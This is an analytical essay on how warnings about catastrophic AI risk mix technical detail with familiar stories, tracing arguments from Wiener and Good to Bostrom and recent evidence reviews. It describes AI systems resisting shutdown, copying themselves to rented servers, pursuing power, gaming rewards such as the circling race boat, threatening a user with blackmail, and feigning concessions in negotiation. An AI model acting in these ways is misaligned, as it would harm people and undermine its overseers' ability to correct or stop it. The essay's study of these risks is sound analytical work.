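# How public debate about catastrophic AI risk uses technical detail and familiar stories

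## What counts as technical detail and what counts as a story

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems will cause death or damage on a very large scale, up to the extinction of humanity. Computer scientists, heads of AI companies, journalists, novelists and politicians all take part in the public debate about it. Critics often complain that the warnings contain too little technical detail for anyone to tell what is supposed to happen or check whether it could. They also complain that the warnings persuade people by drawing on familiar stories, especially the one about a creation that turns on its maker. Either complaint may be fair to some warnings and not others, and judging which requires agreed definitions of technical detail and story.

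### Sizes of disaster

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An AI system that permanently took over every government would be an example even if it killed nobody. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter wording, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale death or damage, whether or not humanity survives it. An example is an engineered virus that kills a tenth of the world's people before dying out.

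*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that humanity might recover from a severe catastrophe, and that it could also lose its agency permanently without an acute catastrophe. Someone who warns of a mass-casualty attack therefore has not described an existential risk until they also explain how the harm would become permanent.

Researchers use "loss of control" for situations of very different severity. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, define it more broadly, as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. An early version of one leading chatbot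 produced messages threatening a user with blackmail and hacking, which meets the broader definition on a loose reading but falls far short of the stricter one. Even the stricter definition need not mean extinction, because situations that nobody can reverse will differ in severity. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes this point in a footnote to the same definition.

### Detail, mechanism, narrative, frame

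Technical detail means statements about which system a speaker has in mind, what it can do, how harm would follow and what the evidence is. The claim "AI can copy itself" contains almost none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, gave more detail in 2025 when it reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on test tasks about obtaining computing power but had uneven results on the other steps of self-replication.

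A mechanism is a step-by-step account of how an AI system would come to cause the harm. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes at length one written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system, far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, to cure cancer as fast as possible. Within hours it has read the literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks it has induced tumours in every living person, because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

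Russell's passage is also a narrative, a story that gives events meaning through actors, a cause and an outcome. It has a well-meaning master and a servant who obeys too literally, a pattern familiar from fairy tales about three wishes. A text can therefore be a story and describe a mechanism at once, so it is useful to ask which steps of the mechanism the story includes. Russell gives the order, the literal aim and the chosen means, but he doesn't explain how a computer program would reach every human body.

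A frame is a way of presenting a subject that highlights some aspects and omits others. Many media researchers use the version in Entman's *Framing* (1993), in which a frame has up to four parts: a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which a civil war abroad was the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the judgement and US support for the other side was the remedy.

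The story of the runaway creation performs the same four functions for AI. The problem is a machine nobody can command, the cause is its makers' ambition, the judgement is that they overreached, and the remedy is to stop building. In a product-safety frame, the problem is a defect, the cause is poor testing, and the remedy is a recall. Neither frame is false, but each leaves out what the other includes, and Entman held that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent when it was described as saving 200 people, but by 22 per cent when the same option was described as leaving 400 to die.

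People also disagree about how to frame AI. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals and on topic models of newspaper articles and tweets. It describes three ongoing disputes, over whether engineers design AI from the top down or it emerges from scale, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. A speaker who warns that AI "wants" power has taken a side in the second dispute before offering any evidence. Researchers can avoid this, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does by defining deception by a system's outputs and their effects, without assumptions about whether or what the system experiences.

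### The usual argument, link by link

Most worked-out arguments for an AI catastrophe have a similar structure. Carlsmith's version has six premises, all of which must come true by 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power is good for. Second, there are strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage in total. Fifth, this grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered. Sixth, that outcome is an existential catastrophe. The six premises can be combined into a chain of five steps.

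| Link | Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI systems become far better than people at the skills that bring power | Performance on long, realistic tasks, and a reason to expect the trend to continue |
| Misaligned aims | Some systems pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend | Wrong aims outside contrived tests, and signs that the error grows with capability |
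| Resistance to correction | Such systems have a reason to avoid shutdown or retraining | Resistance that appears without an instruction to reach a goal at any cost |
| Means of harm | The systems can reach something that kills or disempowers people on a vast scale | A named route, with the access and permissions it requires |
| Failure to stop them | People, institutions and other AI systems do not contain the damage | The record of monitoring, shutdown and emergency response, and an argument that the damage is permanent |

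Every link has to hold, and the probability of each is conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. For example, five links at 80 per cent each give about 33 per cent, while five at 50 per cent give about 3 per cent, so two people who differ modestly about each step can differ tenfold about the conclusion. Carlsmith estimated the overall probability at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. He called the estimate "highly-unstable" and cautioned that he was putting subjective numbers on imprecise claims.

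Evidence about capability is plentiful but quickly becomes outdated. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, still lost track of long tasks and could not run for as long as a loss of control would require. It also noted that the length of the tasks agents can manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

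Misalignment, a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend, can arise in two documented ways. Goal misspecification happens when trainers reward a poor stand-in for what they want. OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and the boat went round in circles, crashing and catching fire, to collect more points. Goal misgeneralisation happens when the system learns the wrong goal from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) found strong evidence of goal misspecification, sparse evidence of goal misgeneralisation, and, at that date, no public case of an AI system seeking power in pursuit of misaligned aims.

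The serious dispute is about how large the misalignment would be. Thorstad notes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument requires misalignment so large that the system would accept the disempowerment of humanity to achieve its goals, and Thorstad doubts that today's methods produce this. He gave GPT-4o the cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed things up. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence because it is a model's self-report about hypothetical conduct, and Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to prioritise tests of behaviour over self-reports.

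### Instrumental convergence

The third link rests on instrumental convergence. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that some intermediate goals raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying switched on is a clear example, because a machine sent to fetch coffee cannot fetch it once someone has turned it off.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2021. In a toy version, an agent that values long-term reward can either switch itself off, which leaves it with one outcome forever, or enter a room where it can choose between two outcomes. Across all the ways of assigning three different rewards to the three outcomes, the highest reward is in the room two-thirds of the time, so the best policy usually avoids the off switch. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, for most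 ways of shuffling the rewards, keeping more options open is at least as likely to be optimal.

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he denies that it establishes a risk of catastrophe. The usefulness of power for many goals does not show that agents will pursue it, let alone that they will pursue it until humanity is permanently disempowered. He writes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He then replaces the single off state with a "Dreamland" of many harmless states, such as counting sheep. In the toy version, with ten such states and two in the room, the best reward is in Dreamland five times in six. So either the danger has an absurdly easy remedy, or counting reward schemes is a poor guide to what a real system will do. Thorstad leans towards the second view.

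Carlsmith's wording allows a reply, since it refers only to *some* deployed systems. If one badly built system among thousands is enough for a catastrophe, the argument needs no claim about most agents. But it then depends more on its final steps, because the other systems and the people running them could try to stop the bad one.

Those last links depend heavily on where people deploy AI systems. An agent with a cloud account can rent servers, for example, while a customer-service chatbot cannot. Laboratory tests of a model also cannot show how a government or a power company would respond to it. Even a sound account of severe harm does not by itself explain how the harm would become permanent despite safeguards and the remaining chances of recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats this as a separate argument that any claim of existential risk needs.

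Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three team members separately rated each study on whether the test measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is not an estimate of its probability. No study did well on whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Perhaps none responsibly could for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test would come close to causing the accident itself. The studies cover systems up to mid-2025, and the team acknowledges that its selection probably favours striking results.

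### Five questions to put to a warning

Five questions help readers compare a warning with this chain. Which system does the speaker mean? What abilities does it have? What steps lead to harm? What is the evidence? If there is a probability, what is it based on? These questions are this reference's own reading aid, not a published or tested instrument.

Here are two warnings about the same danger, both invented for the purpose.

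> AI will soon slip out of our hands, and there will be no second chance.

> A coding agent that is allowed to rent cloud servers could copy itself to them, and the copies would keep running after its owners shut down the original. In 20 trials, agents of this kind made a working copy three times, always after reading that a shutdown was coming. They never passed the identity check for opening a new account. Based on those trials and how fast the agents are improving, I put the chance of a real case within a year at one in fifty.

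The first speaker refers only to "AI", a word that covers both spam filters and hypothetical superintelligences. The speaker describes no abilities, steps or evidence, and says "soon" instead of giving a probability. This is an unspecified threat, a claim that AI is dangerous without saying what the danger is. The second speaker names a type of agent and a permission, distinguishes an ability the agents showed from one they lacked, and gives an order of events. With these details, a reader can object that three copies is a small number, or ask who wrote the shutdown message and whether the instructions hinted at survival. The estimate of one in fifty can't be calculated from three in twenty, so it is still a guess, but the speaker states the basis for it.

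The second warning is also narrower. It ends with a stray program on rented servers, which is not a catastrophe, and leaves out the last two steps of the chain. The first speaker asserts every step but supports none of them.

Whether a passage counts as technical detail or a story doesn't settle whether it is true. The 20 trials never took place, but the paragraph reads as well as if they had. Each step a writer adds to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. A vague warning may be true, and its resemblance to an old story is not evidence against it.

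### Counting what texts contain

Finding out whether warnings in general lack detail requires counting across thousands of texts. Content analysis sorts texts into defined categories and counts them, for instance to tally how many newspaper articles on AI in a given year describe any mechanism of harm. AcaWiki's *Content analysis* excerpts the standard textbook by Klaus Krippendorff, who wants "replicable and valid inferences from texts" but also insists that texts have no qualities independent of a reader. The procedure is a way to accommodate both that aim and that view of texts.

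The researcher first assembles a corpus of texts to sort. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) retrieved 15,539 articles from 18 free news sites and kept 6,055 after removing duplicates, articles in other languages and articles whose body never mentioned AI. The researcher then defines the categories and writes rules for unclear cases, such as whether "AI could bring down the power grid" describes a mechanism or only an outcome. Two people independently sort the same sample, and the researcher compares their answers.

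Raw agreement can make coding look more reliable than it is. Suppose two coders each read 100 articles and each mark ten as containing a mechanism, but only five of the ten are the same articles. They agree on 90 articles, but 85 of those are ones that neither coder marked. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by dividing the observed disagreement by the disagreement that chance would produce, then subtracting the result from one. Here it is about 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Mapping the terminology of the early rescue chain*, a 2026 protocol for coding medical terms, treats 0.80 as satisfactory and 0.67 to 0.80 as tentative. Below that, the coders go back to their rules.

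Some researchers reject the demand for scores that measure agreement between coders. Anthis and colleagues had one person code their interviews, and they caution that requiring such scores holds interpretive work to standards designed for measurement. That is reasonable when the aim is to discover which categories people think in. But it doesn't justify publishing a percentage without checking agreement, because the figure means little if a second reader would have produced a different one.

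Counting can establish how common something is in one corpus and whether it has become more common, but not whether the texts' claims are true, why the numbers changed, or what readers took away. Entman adds that coders who simply total positive and negative remarks give a headline and a stray clause equal weight. Length also matters, because a missing mechanism means something quite different in a newspaper article than in a tweet. In the corpora that Anthis and colleagues built, newspaper articles averaged 789 words and tweets averaged 24.

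## Fiction, early warnings and the first press studies, up to 2022

People told stories about dangerous artificial beings long before computers existed. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, point to Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who guarded Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. Talos did what his maker intended, but the stories that recur in the AI debate are about things going wrong. The cause differs between these stories, so each one suggests a different remedy.

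### The rebel, the rival species and the wish

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, abandons it in disgust and loses his brother, his best friend and his wife to its revenge. The creature is gentle until everyone it meets rejects it, so the harm comes from neglect and the remedy would have been better care. One episode is closer to a modern argument about extinction. The creature demands a mate, and Frankenstein half builds her, then tears her apart for fear that the pair would breed "a race of devils" and endanger humanity. A growing population of such creatures might threaten the species in a way that a single murderer can't, and Frankenstein acts on that possibility without knowing whether the two could have had children.

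Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company sells millions of artificial workers made of synthetic flesh. Governments buy them as soldiers, people stop working and then stop having children, and a scientist at the factory makes some of the robots more like humans in temperament. The robots revolt and kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. Čapek explains more than Shelley does about how the catastrophe happens, since the robots are numerous and armed only because customers bought and armed them. But he is vague about how changing the temperament of a few robots leads to a shared plan to exterminate humanity.

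In 1863, Samuel Butler described an existential catastrophe that required neither a revolt nor any deaths. He was farming sheep in New Zealand and wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that machines were evolving much faster than people. He expected humans to keep improving machines for their own convenience until they themselves became something like domestic animals, well treated but in charge of nothing. A column in the Taipei Times (2023) traces his idea to Charles Darwin, whose *On the Origin of Species* had appeared four years earlier, on the grounds that readers who accepted that species replace one another could imagine something replacing humanity. Butler's remedy was to destroy every machine at once, though he was a satirist and it is hard to tell how seriously he meant it.

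Some stories are about a servant that obeys too literally, rather than one that rebels or evolves. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery. In Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797), the apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water but doesn't know the words that stop it. The trouble comes from the difference between what the person asked for and what they wanted, so the remedy is to choose the request more carefully or keep a way to cancel it.

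Cold War fiction added a computer that controls missiles. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), which became a film in 1970, the United States hands its nuclear weapons to a sealed computer because a machine can't panic. The computer finds a Soviet counterpart and links up with it. When the two governments cut the connection, the machines fire missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus prevents war, as it was built to do, by ruling the world, so this is also a wish-granter story.

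*The Terminator* (1984) barely explains why its defence network, Skynet, attacks humanity. The 1991 sequel explains that Skynet's operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, so it fires at Russia because the counterattack will kill the people trying to stop it. This explanation includes both resistance to correction and a specific means of harm, two steps that many real warnings omit. The film's best-known image, a metal skeleton with red eyes, plays no part in it.

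Newspapers applied such stories to real computers almost as soon as the first ones were built. An Oxford University Press (2018) blog post collects press reports on the computers of Alan Turing, the British mathematician. Journalists warned that people could become "degenerate serfs", or go extinct as victims of "their own brain products". When engineers showed the public a pilot model of Turing's ACE computer, which did arithmetic, the press found it nearly as frightening as the atom bomb. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey of science fiction, begins its list of themes with the domination of man by machines and traces it to Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a nation has smashed its machines.

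The best-known classification of these stories came much later, when Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction and sorted the hopes and fears in them into four pairs. The hope of a much longer life is paired with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life without work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant. The hope that machines will fulfil people's desires is paired with the fear that humans will no longer need one another, and the hope that AI will give its owners power over others is paired with the fear that it will turn on them. In each pair, the hope becomes the fear when people lose control. The classification doesn't measure how common each kind of story is, and other readers might have divided the same 300 works differently.

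Only the last pair contains an uprising. Dihal argues in a Cambridge lecture that the idea of an intelligent servant inherently connects hope and fear, because the abilities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes would also let it choose not to. In 1960, a mathematician made almost the same point about slaves.

### Wiener, Samuel and Good

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was IBM's work on checkers. A simple program chose moves by giving fixed weights to factors such as the number and mobility of its pieces. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights towards those associated with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could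 beat its programmer, although its endgame remained clumsy.

Wiener thought that engineers might well use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear missiles. They couldn't train such a machine on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably leave nobody alive. They would have to use a war game with rules for scoring victory. If those rules differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won the game but destroyed the nation.

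He then explained that the operators might not step in, because people can correct a machine only after noticing that something is wrong, and a fast machine may finish before they notice. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over. He illustrated the problem with the stories of the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie and the monkey's paw, and with an industrial example in which managers program a bottle factory for maximum output and go bankrupt among unsold bottles. He concluded that when people can't interrupt a machine, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

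This is a fairly complete mechanism for 1960. Wiener names a type of system, an ability that existing programs had shown, a mistake in specifying the aim and a reason the mistake might go uncorrected. He gives no probability, and he makes the large jump from checkers to missiles by analogy. Elsewhere in the article he relies on a weaker argument about slavery, in which masters want slaves to be both clever and obedient although "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Unlike the war-game argument, this one assumes that a capable machine would have a will of its own to set against its owner's.

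Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have come from the programmer, either directly or through rules the programmer supplied. Samuel allowed that programs might one day rewrite their own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told them how. However far this process went, he argued, the machines would still be carrying out human wishes and would not develop a will of their own.

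Samuel's reply works against Wiener's slave comparison but is much weaker against his war game, where the danger came from a machine that carried out its instructions faithfully. OpenAI's circling race boat had no will either, and every step it took followed from a scoring rule that people had written. Samuel and Wiener agreed on most of the facts about learning programs but disagreed on whether writing a machine's instructions amounts to controlling what it does. The boat slightly supports Wiener's view that it does not.

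Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted for an editor of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) blamed Wiener for "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged the fears largely unjustified, since computers had done a great deal of good. He was right that Wiener had misjudged some of the technology. In 1952, Wiener had expected computers to remain poor at handling information, which became their main use. But twenty years without a disaster was weak evidence against a warning about learning machines in charge of fast, irreversible decisions, because very few people had yet used them that way.

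Magazines of the 1960s covered both sides of this argument. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interviewer for U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener whether computers would someday get the upper hand. He replied that there was definitely such a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness" in people who did not bother to learn what machines could and could not do. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in *Fortune*, Burck (1964) argued, much as Samuel had, that a computer's conclusions followed from its data and its program, and that a programmer had to tell it in minute detail how to do a task.

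The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, supplied the idea that most later warnings depend on. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, first published in 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

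Good's argument shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not how large the improvements would be. If the first redesign adds ten points of ability, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on, the total never reaches 20 however long the process runs. An explosion requires each generation to find the next improvement about as easy as the last, or easier. Good did have a technical programme for building the first machine, based on a theory of how groups of brain cells store meaning and memory, but it did not cover what the machine might do afterwards.

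Good's paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. It presents the need for the machine to be docile as a condition, not as a warning. Good later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a spaceship's computer kills most of the crew. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which the writer James Barrat published years later, Good said he now suspected that "survival" in the paper's first sentence should read "extinction".

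### A film and a presidential directive

The clearest case of a computer story reaching a government is *WarGames*, which opened in the United States on 3 June 1983. A teenager looking for new video games dials into a computer at NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. Like the machine Wiener had imagined, the computer has learned war from games. It can't tell this game from a real war, and it begins working out the launch codes. It comes close to destroying the world, and stops only after playing noughts and crosses against itself and finding that nobody wins.

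Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, used interviews and documents in the Reagan Library to reconstruct President Ronald Reagan's response to the film. Reagan saw it at Camp David the night after it opened. The next Wednesday, in a meeting about arms talks with the Soviet Union, he put down his notes, told the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think".

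Vessey could answer quickly because specialists had worried about this for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, had written that anyone with the right skills could break into a network once people could reach it from unprotected places. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer, was a friend of Ware's and knew that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese networks. The film's writers had also consulted Ware. They had asked him whether an outsider could telephone a NORAD computer, and he had told them that some officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends.

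Reagan signed NSDD-145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), 15 months after his question. The directive declared government systems "highly susceptible to interception" and unauthorised access, created a steering group of cabinet officers and made the director of the NSA the national manager for computer security. It deals only with people breaking into machines and does not mention the film's other threat, a computer that starts a war by itself.

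New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* counts the film among the best examples of fiction directly influencing policy in Washington. That is mostly fair, though the directive has older roots. Reagan ordered his officials to continue programmes from PD-24, a Carter administration directive on protecting communications. A draft in the CIA's archive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated only three months after the film opened. Officials could have written it in that time in response to the president's question, but they may already have had much of the text in mind. Most likely, the film brought Ware's old warning to the top of government and sped up work that would have come eventually.

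Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, objected to putting an intelligence agency in charge of civilian computers and got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive. According to the website Hack Curio, legislators also screened *WarGames* while drafting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the first US law on hacking. People later made a similar link between a president's film-watching and the 2023 executive order on AI.

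Reagan's question, "Could someone break into our most sensitive computers?", led to action because experts could check it. Latham already knew the answer from US operations. But nobody in 1983 could have said within a week whether a learning machine would one day pursue the wrong aim.

### Paperclips, demons and Terminator pictures

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom tried to supply the missing steps. It opens with a fable about sparrows that want an owl to help them build nests and decide to find an owl egg before working out how to tame owls. The rest is mostly argument. Bostrom combined Good's intelligence explosion with his own earlier argument about instrumental convergence, and described how a system might behave well while weak and turn against people once strong. He also described a takeover in stages, from secret preparation to an open strike, and suggested that the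 strike might use tiny factories that released nerve gas across the globe.

Bostrom's paperclip example, which he first used in a 2003 essay, became much more famous than the argument around it. A factory gives a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI turns the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. Bostrom pointed out that asking for exactly one million paperclips doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly and keeps using resources to check. The example shows that an AI with a harmless-sounding goal and enough ability can be lethal without any malice. It is not evidence that developers would build a system with a single, unlimited goal, and Bostrom did not use it as such.

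A critic in City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?* calls the scenario absurd and "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The scenario does descend from that story, as Wiener had pointed out. But the critic also describes Bostrom as believing that machines "will be hostile to us", when the paperclip example is meant to show that machines could be dangerous without being hostile. People who remember stories about machines rebelling tend to see rebellion even in a story about a machine that obeys.

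Famous people's warnings from those years contained much less of the reasoning. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC, in an interview about an update to his speech software, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself ever faster, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete. This repeated ideas from Good and Butler but didn't explain how people would die. That spring Hawking and three fellow scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, had been more specific in the *Independent*. They imagined machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating leaders and inventing weapons that people could not understand, but they began with the science-fiction film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas.

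Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and described the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure that he can control it. This is a familiar story about overconfident people losing control of something powerful, and it includes no technical detail about which AI system would be involved, or when and how it would happen.

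Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from technology, complained that editors usually illustrated articles about these warnings with an evil-looking armed robot. He thought the pictures made readers fear conscious, wicked robots, when his own concern was competent systems with the wrong goals. He wrote that such a system would need only an internet connection, not a body. Some AI researchers objected to the warnings themselves. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 a panel convened by Stanford University found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, but Bostrom's argument was about a threat whose date was unknown.

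### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down

In June 2017 Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and the Georgia Institute of Technology published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on programs that negotiate. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had private values for the items. The researchers first trained the programs to imitate several thousand bargaining conversations between people. Then they let copies practise against each other and rewarded them for the value of the deal they got.

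When the researchers let both programs keep learning during practice, the programs' messages drifted from English into strings of repeated words, because the reward didn't depend on using proper English. The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, so they kept one fixed as a model of a human speaker and trained the other against it.

*Fast Company* published a version of this story in mid-July that included the point about rewards. By the end of the month other outlets were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language, and in some versions engineers had panicked and pulled the plug. Musk and Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had just argued in public about whether AI was dangerous, which made the story timely. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that programs that develop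 their own codes had been a research subject for decades, and that changing the settings of an experiment is not shutting down an AI, any more than stopping a job on a computer is.

The false version seemed more detailed than most warnings, with a named company, chatbots called Alice and Bob, and an eerie-looking transcript. It also had a plot from *Colossus*, in which two machines talk privately and frightened humans cut the connection. The facts about the system were roughly right, but the motive for stopping was invented. Readers could not have known that without reading the paper or hearing from the researchers.

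A less noticed passage in the paper is more relevant to later worries about AI. The trained program sometimes asked for an item that was worth nothing to it, then gave the item up as if making a concession. According to the paper, nobody had designed this behavior, which emerged because it got better deals.

### Measuring the coverage

By 2022, studies of press coverage of AI had measured mood, sources, frames and reactions, but none had counted how often articles explained step by step how AI would cause a catastrophe.

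Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), searched *The New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid online workers to rate each of the roughly 8,000 paragraphs for optimism or pessimism and to mark specific hopes and concerns. Discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. In the later years, worries about loss of control, ethics and jobs grew, as did hopes for healthcare and education. One American newspaper doesn't represent the whole press, but *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a separate analysis that also failed to support the idea that news coverage of AI was negative.

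In Britain the coverage was largely about products rather than warnings. For *An Industry-Led Debate*, J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen at the Reuters Institute in Oxford analysed 760 articles from six news outlets in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Musk, who was the person most identified with the warnings and also sold cars that used AI, appeared in about 12 per cent of the articles.

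The largest count came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 US news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used lists of words and phrases to find four frames. "Competition" treats AI as a race, "Killer Robots" as weapons that choose their own targets, "World Without Work" as a replacement for human labour and "Economic Gold Rush" as a source of wealth.

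Only 3,207 of the articles, or 2.6 per cent, used any of the four frames. Competition occurred 1,702 times, World Without Work 688, Economic Gold Rush 670 and Killer Robots 480. Killer Robots peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, when it was almost as common as Competition. Imbrie and colleagues link this peak to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which was very active that year. By 2020 Killer Robots was the rarest of the four, with 96 occurrences against 728 for Competition. They conclude that the media had increasingly moved on to other frames, despite the influence of the *Terminator* films on the popular imagination.

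These numbers are good evidence that talk of an AI race grew while talk of autonomous weapons shrank, but they don't show how often the press warned of extinction. The search terms for Killer Robots included "existential risk", "threat to humanity" and "autonomy", so an article about a military drone could fall in the same category as one about superintelligence. The search could also miss warnings phrased in other words, such as Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race, which contains none of the terms that Imbrie and colleagues list. Their sources included PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases and accounted for 671 of the occurrences, more than any newspaper. *The New York Times* accounted for a quarter of the Killer Robots total.

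Surveys suggest that the frightening stories stayed with audiences even though much of the coverage was cheerful. Cave and Dihal, with Kate Coughlan, turned the four hopes and four fears in their classification into eight short narratives and showed them to a representative sample of just over a thousand people in the UK. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI extending life, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of respondents thought that AI meant robots. Only the narratives about automation were better known than the idea of AI becoming more powerful than humans.

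It is hard to tell whether films caused this worry. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 CBS News poll in which only 19 per cent of Americans had seen none of several AI films, and another survey in which 58 per cent said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. But a worried person who has seen *The Terminator* might have worried anyway, and hardly anyone has seen none of the films, which leaves few people for comparison. Kelley and colleagues' own survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, in July 2019, found people more open-minded than the British survey did. The most common view was that AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens.

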